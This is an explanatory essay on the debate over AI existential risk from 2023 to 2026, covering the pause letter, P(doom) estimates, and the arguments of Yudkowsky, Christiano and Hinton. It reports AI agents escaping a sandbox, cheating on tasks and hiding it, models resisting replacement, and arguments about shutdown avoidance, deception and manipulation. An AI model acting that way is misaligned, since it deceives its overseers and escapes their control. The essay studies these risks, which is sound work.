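# What AI researchers feared in 2023 and 2024: views on existential risk, who held them, and what followed inside the companies

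## What the concern was and where it stood before 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. A small number of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers discussed the idea for decades, mostly at the edge of computer science or outside it. In 2023 it became a public dispute among the field's best-known researchers and the heads of its leading companies.

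In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning, a risk that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers both extinction, in which everyone dies, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, conceivably even in comfort, but have no say over what happens to them and no way of getting it back. The exact boundary is hard to state because potential comes in degrees. A population with one chance in a thousand of escaping a tyranny has lost most of its prospects but not all, and if it does escape, the loss was not permanent. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

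AI could lead to such an outcome through misuse, when people use it to cause harm, for instance to design a virus. It could also do so through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Competition between companies or countries makes both more likely, since a developer that pauses to test its system may fall behind one that does not. Most of the dispute in 2023 was about loss of control.

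### The argument in steps

The argument uses a few terms of art. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ: OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, defined it by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the job of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In outline, the case for expecting loss of control runs like this:

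1. AI may come to surpass people at the activities that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones people meant it to have.
3. Whatever those goals are, it would have reason to gather resources and resist correction.
4. In a conflict with people, the more capable side may win, and win for good.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith set out a longer version of the argument for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on this risk. Carlsmith asked whether six things would all happen by 2070: (1) it would become feasible to build powerful systems that plan and understand how power works; (2) there would be strong incentives to build them; (3) safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the dangerous ones would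 seek power in ways nobody intended, doing over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem would grow until it disempowered more or less all of humanity; and (6) this would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith bases the first step on the limits of the human brain, whose neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and which has to fit inside a skull. Computers don't have those limits, and they already beat people at particular tasks. His argument does not require AI to improve itself explosively or one system to dominate all the others. Many of the computer scientists who rejected the alarm in 2023 and 2024 disputed this step, because they thought machines of this kind were distant or that current methods would never produce them. Researchers who put present harms first, meaning damage that AI already does through discrimination, surveillance, fraud and exploited labour, often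 shared that doubt. They also had a complaint about priorities, which would stand even if all four steps were sound.

The second step begins with the engineering problem that people can rarely write down exactly what they want. Developers instead reward a system for something they can measure, and the system can earn that reward without doing what they wanted. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples, although he rejects the argument as a whole. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, imagined the same failure in a superintelligence. Told to cure cancer as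 fast as possible, it gives everyone alive tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

Thorstad replies that a system able to read the whole medical literature would hardly interpret its orders so crudely. When he put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that modern models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence of what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, will do when it has a job to finish. In OpenAI's tests between May and July 2026, some agents escaped an isolated software environment and reached the internet, and some cheated on tasks they could not complete honestly and tried to hide it. The agents went on to hack the AI company Hugging Face. That was very far from an existential catastrophe, but it is a reason to watch what agents do as well as ask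 them what they would do.

The third step depends on what researchers call instrumental subgoals, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any other goal. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a further precondition, meaning that some systems would know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Such a system could behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

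Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, denied the third step outright. He held that a machine has no drive to preserve itself unless someone builds one in. Thorstad's objection is narrower. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue power. He argues that the usual arguments do not establish a third, far stronger claim, that these agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

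The distinction is fair, and much writing on the subject slides from the first claim to the last. But the bank example works because Thorstad has those other values, and the second step casts doubt on whether AI systems will have them firmly enough to hold under pressure. So whether one step is right depends largely on whether the other is. There is now some experimental evidence on the milder claims. In a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, models in some contrived situations disobeyed direct orders so that they would not be replaced, even when people in the scenario would die as a result.

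For the fourth step, writers often compare people with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive and "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people will shape the machines they build. Sceptics about this step expect the first failures to be small, so that people notice and correct them, or expect many AI systems to keep one another in check. A few philosophers deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous.

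### P(doom) and what the numbers mean

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied them. He arrived at about 5% by 2070, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. With six premises, raising each probability from 60% to 70% more than doubles the result, from just under 5% to nearly 12%.

P(doom) is the common name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum where people discussed AI risk. It apparently first appeared there in a 2009 comment, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. People often use the name for estimates of different things.

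Lists of such estimates put Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at 5% to 50%, based on an interview he gave in 2011. The interviewer asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI". Legg answered that it made a great difference whether this meant within a year of something like human-level AI or within a million years. For the shorter span he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. His range therefore covers only extinction within about a year of roughly human-level AI, with no date set for its arrival, and is conditional on the AI being badly built. Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional, includes disempowerment and covers the period to 2070.

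A person's estimate can change a lot depending on which outcome they are estimating. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. An estimate depends just as much on what it assumes. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrives, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, can honestly report either 20% or 10%. Some people also keep two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that allows for the views of colleagues who disagree. A percentage given without these details roughly indicates how worried someone is, but it is a poor basis for ranking people.

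### From Turing to the AI companies

The idea that machines might take over is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" if they came to out-think people. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on the history of such warnings, he thought the prospect was remote, but that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

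I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how this could happen. A machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "explosion". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people, which is now called the alignment problem. He was still hopeful, and Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes later finding an unpublished 1998 note in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival"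 should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same direction, but earlier in life. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. Within a few years he had come to think that AI might be disastrous, and the institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, turned to preventing that. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treated Good's intelligence explosion as the danger to guard against. In Yudkowsky's own account, the AI would neither hate people nor love them, but might destroy them because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

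Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, which became a best-seller. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Also in 2014, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark warned in a newspaper article that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Russell's support mattered a good deal because he was a mainstream AI researcher.

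The field was still tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes at about $1 million each, and noted a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research grants. Larger sums followed. In 2018, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended up to about £13.4 million over three years for Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

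Meanwhile, some of the people who took the danger most seriously were founding companies to build the technology. Legg started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found the idea "completely bonkers". In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and feared that once the mainstream began to worry, companies or governments might start an arms race. NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported that Google agreed to create a safety and ethics review board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million.

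OpenAI grew out of distrust of that purchase as well as fear of the technology. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May of that year he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". According to two of the other founders, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk worried that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". Twelve days after Altman's email, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reported his remark that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". OpenAI opened that December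 as a non-profit. In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which they presented as an AI safety company. Three competing laboratories now had founders who cited the same danger. Good had blamed such competition for his change of mind.

### Language models, ChatGPT and GPT-4

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers give it a huge amount of text, broken into short pieces, and it guesses each piece from the ones before it. After each guess, a procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make the right answer a little more likely next time. To predict well across all kinds of writing, the model has to learn grammar, facts and computer code, and acquire some ability to reason. The developers then train it further on examples and human ratings so that it answers questions helpfully.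 Nobody writes the rules it follows, so even its developers cannot determine what it is aiming for just by looking inside it.

Specialists had watched these models improve for several years before the public met them on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could draft a letter, explain a theorem or write a short program. Microsoft added a rival to its search engine in February 2023, and Google released its own in March. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, its new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the bottom tenth. Earlier AI systems had mostly been very good at one thing, such as chess or Go, but a single one of these models did passably or well at hundreds of tasks that nobody had built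 it for. The models had improved largely through more data and computing power, which the companies could keep buying. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, half expected AGI by 2061 and the rest later or never. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies these models, cut his own estimate of the time until AGI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less.

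## The pause letter and the alignment researchers, March to May 2023

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked developers not to train anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. Its staff had personally approached hundreds of researchers and executives before the letter became public about a week later.

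The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked "all AI labs" to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. This central demand was narrow, because only a few companies could train such systems and work on smaller ones could continue. The pause had to be public and verifiable and had to include every key developer. If the developers could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outsiders would audit the rules. The letter did not explain how anyone would tell whether a partly trained system was more powerful than GPT-4.

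The reasons were much broader. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cited Bostrom and Carlsmith alongside a paper by researchers who put present harms first and objected to the letter for that reason. The institute also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power, and declared that "that point is now."

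By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are not among the prominent names the institute published. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign, and later called the idea of a pause "silly". No leading laboratory announced a pause.

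### What a signature meant

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked some of the early signatories why they had signed for *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The sample is small and self-selected, so its proportions can't be generalized to the other 27,000 signatories. But the early signatories matter more than their number suggests, because their names gave the letter its authority.

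Hardly any of the signatories interviewed expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former software executive, doubted that anyone who signed the letter did. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, one of the most eminent computer scientists on the list, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read it all. Most did not share the apocalyptic fears. They worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, AI weapons and the power of a few companies. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming.

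They signed because they wanted the industry to slow down and thought a public letter might help. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would give cautious companies some cover. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act and expected little from the signatures themselves. The group also included firm believers in the larger danger, such as the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

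The 27,565 signatories therefore judged that publishing the letter would do more good than harm, but it is a mistake to assume that they all feared extinction. Struckman and Kupiec could not establish how many did, since people with reservations may have been especially willing to discuss them.

The lack of a signature is also a poor guide to what someone believed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger, although Nate Soares, the executive director of his institute, did sign.

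### Yudkowsky's case that there is only one try

In an article for TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected those who had called for it. But he said the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Computer scientists had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superintelligence safe could well take at least half as long.

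He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. They would enforce the ban even against countries that had not agreed to it, by bombing a data centre if necessary. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional strikes, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

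The reasoning behind this is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of about forty arguments that he posted on LessWrong in June 2022. It sets a low bar for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system that could do something decisive for humanity and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks they could also work it out themselves within a century if they could fail as often as they liked.

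They cannot, he argues. Engineers normally build something, watch it break and build it better, but a mistake in the goals of an AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to correct it. People can experiment on weaker systems first, but at some point they have to run one that could kill them, and its goals have to be right the first time. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, made a milder version of the point to Struckman and Kupiec, saying that on one possible path "you only have one shot at getting something right".

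Yudkowsky argued that building only weak systems would not avoid the test, because somebody else would build a strong one. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. In his view, the leader would have to use its AI for what he called a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop all the others. His example was destroying every graphics processor, the kind of chip AI systems run on, though he said he did not recommend it. An AI that could do this would be extremely dangerous, so its makers would need to have aligned it first.

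Much of the rest of the list explains why ordinary training would not produce such a system. Developers cannot let a model make lethal mistakes and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks its abilities will carry over much better than its goals. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training. His example is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. Inspecting the system's internal workings would help less than one might hope, because training a model until a detector stops finding hostile thoughts partly teaches it to have hostile thoughts that the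 detector misses.

Yudkowsky's near-certainty also depends on how he frames the problem. Carlsmith treated catastrophe as an outcome that required six things to go wrong, so every doubt about a premise lowered his estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky treats survival as an outcome that requires several difficult things to go right, so doubts about a safeguard raise his estimate. Because both framings affect the estimate, two people who agreed about most of the details could still end up far apart.

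Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, answered the claim about a single try in a June 2022 reply to the list. He accepted that people would get only one first attempt with a system able to take over, but denied that they could learn nothing useful from failures before then. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear late. For instance, a system has little reason to deceive its makers until it is clever enough to see what it would gain.

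Later events support part of Christiano's argument. In 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated on tasks and tried to hide it. This was a dangerous kind of behaviour, but the agents were still far too weak to take over, and researchers could study it. Researchers still cannot check whether a remedy that works on those agents would work on a much more capable system, which is the part of the argument that worries Yudkowsky most.

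Yudkowsky's own view has hardly changed. *The Problem*, an introduction he co-wrote, says the "expected outcome is human extinction" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current knowledge and methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. In September 2025 he and Soares made the same case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

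### Christiano's three numbers

Christiano's estimates were much lower, and he was unusually careful to say what each one measured. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human ratings that made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable. After leaving OpenAI, he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In late April 2023 he gave a few percentages on the Bankless podcast, saw that people were misreading them, and set them out separately in a short post, *My views on "doom"*.

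In the post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points were for a takeover by AI systems that people build, and 7 for cases in which those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years.

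These cannot be added together, because the same event can count towards all three. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects charts that people drew to show the overlaps. Christiano's breakdown can also be rearranged into outcomes that exclude one another:

| Outcome | Chance | Counts as takeover (22%) | Counts as most people dying (20%) | Counts as a ruined future (46%) |
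|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive at least that long | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

About a third of the 46% therefore involves neither a takeover nor mass death. Christiano's examples were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology changed very fast. In half of the takeover cases most people are still alive ten years later, mainly because he thought AI systems might care about humans a little. Yudkowsky gives almost no weight to the possibility that they would. The last row also includes some bad outcomes. One reader pointed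 out that an immortal dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years and then fall, which would be dreadful but not irreversible.

Christiano warned readers not to rely on his numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. Only the 15% chance of a takeover by systems that people build was closely related to his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. His figures also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. He told a commenter that without any such effort the 15% would be more like 50%, though he was not sure that "no effort" was a coherent scenario.

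News coverage left out most of this. On 3 May Fortune (2023) quoted two remarks from the podcast: a "10 to 20% chance" of a takeover with many or most humans dead, and a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reached human level. The headline of Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) included only the second, although the summary beneath it gave the first. Christiano had used the word "doom" himself, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that everyone dies, and he put the chance of most people dying at 20%.

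Seven weeks earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed Christiano's estimate as 10 to 20%. That figure and the one in the May headlines were estimates for different questions, so anyone who compared them would have wrongly concluded that his fear had roughly tripled since March.

### From 1% to more than 90%

Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog that often covers AI risk, listed estimates of the danger to show how much worried people disagreed: 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill, 35% for the forecaster Eli Lifland and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The blog estimated that the average person working on alignment would say about 30%. People who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of working on it, so that average is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

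Several alignment researchers were nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, put the risk above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years before. He worried more about competition than about a single decisive failure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper from the week of the pause letter, he argued that companies and armies would keep handing power to whichever systems gave them an advantage, and that over time this would favour systems that gather influence and escape human control. Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture and had signed the letter, put the risk at 90% or more by late 2024.

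Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, answered "10 to 90%" in the summer of 2023, a range that excludes only near-certainty either way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had explained a similar range in 2022 by saying that he had little sympathy with anyone highly confident either that AI would take over or that it would not. On that view, both Yudkowsky and the people who dismissed him claimed to know more than anyone could. Astral Codex Ten listed Karnofsky at 50%, with a note that this was for "a somewhat related question".

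Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had studied the same arguments, but their estimate of the risk was among the lowest. Belrose researched the inner workings of language models at EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy had co-founded, and Pope was a doctoral student in machine learning. Their November 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

Belrose and Pope mainly argued that training gives people far more influence over an AI than anyone has ever had over another person. Parents can shape a child only from outside, with words, rewards and punishments, while developers can read and change every number in a neural network, copy the network, reset it and test it in thousands of staged situations. Training acts on all of those numbers at once. Most children grow up with reasonably decent values although their parents have much cruder tools,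 so Belrose and Pope expected developers to do at least as well. They also thought each generation of controllable systems could help people control the next.

Pope had already attacked the comparison with evolution in March 2023. He argued that evolution selected genes and never directly adjusted what people valued. The genes built a brain with crude rewards such as pleasure and pain, and each person learned their values from experience. A couple using contraception are acting on those learned values, and no training process ever taught them to maximise their descendants. AI developers do adjust learned values directly, so in his view the human case is a poor guide to what training an AI will do.

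In February 2024 Belrose and Pope addressed another common argument, that training will probably produce a system that behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals, because countless such systems are possible. They replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot work at all. The great majority of networks that fit a set of training examples give nonsense on new ones, yet training reliably finds networks that do well on them, so it evidently does not pick at random.

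These objections seriously weaken the analogy and the counting argument, but they do less to weaken Yudkowsky's point about measurement. A developer who can change every number in a network still has to know which changes would make it honest, and training responds only to behaviour that somebody thought to check. OpenAI had all the access that Belrose and Pope describe when it trained the agents that cheated in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the title of their essay.

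### Christiano's warning of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee, and published his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

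The 15% estimate reflects much more alarm than the 22% of 2023, because it covers a takeover within three years, while the earlier figure covered a takeover at any time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in a year AI systems had become far better at working alone, at hacking and at speeding up AI research.

Christiano's reasons begin with that research, all of which OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to do within 18 months. He thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automating the research could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Christiano thought that within six months the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had since the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models are based on, and that the result would be superintelligence.

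His other reason is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for success and pushing them to get as much reward as they can. That could lead an agent to undermine human control, gather power and hide what it has done. Researchers had long thought this possible in theory, and Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested it was more than that. Training on rewards also weakens the case that Belrose and Pope made in 2023, when models learned mostly by imitating human text and picked up a good deal of human common sense from it. An agent that learns from rewards has more opportunity to discover tricks that no person would approve of.

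The press again had trouble reporting Christiano's numbers and position accurately. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) counted the statement as support for someone else's prediction of extinction, although Christiano's percentages were for loss of control. He did write that most people "could die" if that happened. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, where he described a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The subtitle of *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), "AI will probably kill most of us", goes beyond what Wells reports Christiano saying. The coin flip was for a takeover if nobody slowed down, and Christiano called it only "reasonably likely" that many people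 would die in one.

A few days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. This may be a rise from September's 4%, or just a rougher statement of the same estimate, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

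Christiano's view of what to do has moved closer to that of the people who wanted a pause in 2023. He told Patel that the laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence still in development, and the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. He thought no current alignment method had a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves, a plan that Yudkowsky had described in TIME as getting a future AI to "do our AI alignment homework".

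## Why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began worrying about AI late, after spending their careers building it, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano had worried for years before ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, which include large language models. In the spring of 2023 both said they had misjudged how soon AI might surpass people, and at the end of May both signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

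Hinton announced in a New York Times interview on 1 May 2023 that he had resigned from Google. He was 75 and had worked there since 2013, when Google bought his company for $44 million. He left partly because of his age and partly so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said in another interview, quoted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023). He was not protesting against Google, which he told the BBC had been "very responsible". But he said that he regretted his life's work because people might misuse it, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

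### Why digital intelligence might be the better kind

Hinton had long believed that computer models were no match for the brain. He changed his mind mainly because a neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any suitable computer running the same program with the same weights will behave the same way, so a developer can run thousands of identical copies. The developer can train each copy on different data, combine the resulting changes to the weights, and apply them to every copy, so that each gains what all the others learned. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

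Unlike copies of a neural network, people cannot share what they learn by exchanging connection strengths. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, even if someone could read them out. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to rebuild it from them. In a talk two days after his resignation became public, Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics, which one person can pass on to another only by "a long, painful process", as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A sentence carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information, while copies of a network that exchange weights can pass on billions of numbers at a time.

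Hinton thought digital intelligence had two further advantages over the brain. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but, by his estimate, contained a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person, so its training might be storing more in each connection than the brain can. And if a model's hardware is destroyed, the model can be run on other hardware as long as somebody has kept the weights, which Hinton described as immortality that isn't available to humans.

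The brain's great advantage is its low energy use. Bengio estimated that it runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips of the kind that trained the leading models uses roughly a million. In his last years at Google, Hinton had looked for ways to run neural networks on low-power analogue hardware. But each analogue device, like each brain, is slightly different, so weights that work on one will not work on another. Engineers would have to give up copying weights between machines to save energy, and thinking about that trade-off made Hinton see how valuable the copying was.

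This is a good argument that digital systems can accumulate more knowledge than people, but a less convincing one that they are the better kind of intelligence overall. The copies of a chatbot in use in 2023 pooled what they learned during training, but they did not keep learning together from their conversations. They had also been trained on vastly more text than any person could read, which suggests that a brain learns more from each example. Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 reasoned less well than people, though he expected that to change fast. His argument supports the first step of the case for loss of control, that AI may come to surpass people, but it does not establish what such an AI would do.

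### Subgoals and manipulation

Hinton used the idea of instrumental subgoals to explain why an AI system might seek control. Unlike people, AI systems have no built-in motives such as finding food and staying alive. But a system with a large task has to break it into smaller ones, so developers have good reason to let it set its own subgoals. Hinton noted that some versions of ChatGPT could already do this. He expected such a system to discover quickly that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with everything else. When the BBC asked him to say more about bad actors, he described a worst case in which Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to set their own subgoals, but his reasoning does not require anyone to have bad intentions.

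The system also wouldn't need a body, because it could get people to act for it. It would have read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. "If you can manipulate people," Hinton said, apparently thinking of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself." He also doubts that people could just switch a dangerous AI off, because it could talk the person at the switch out of pressing it.

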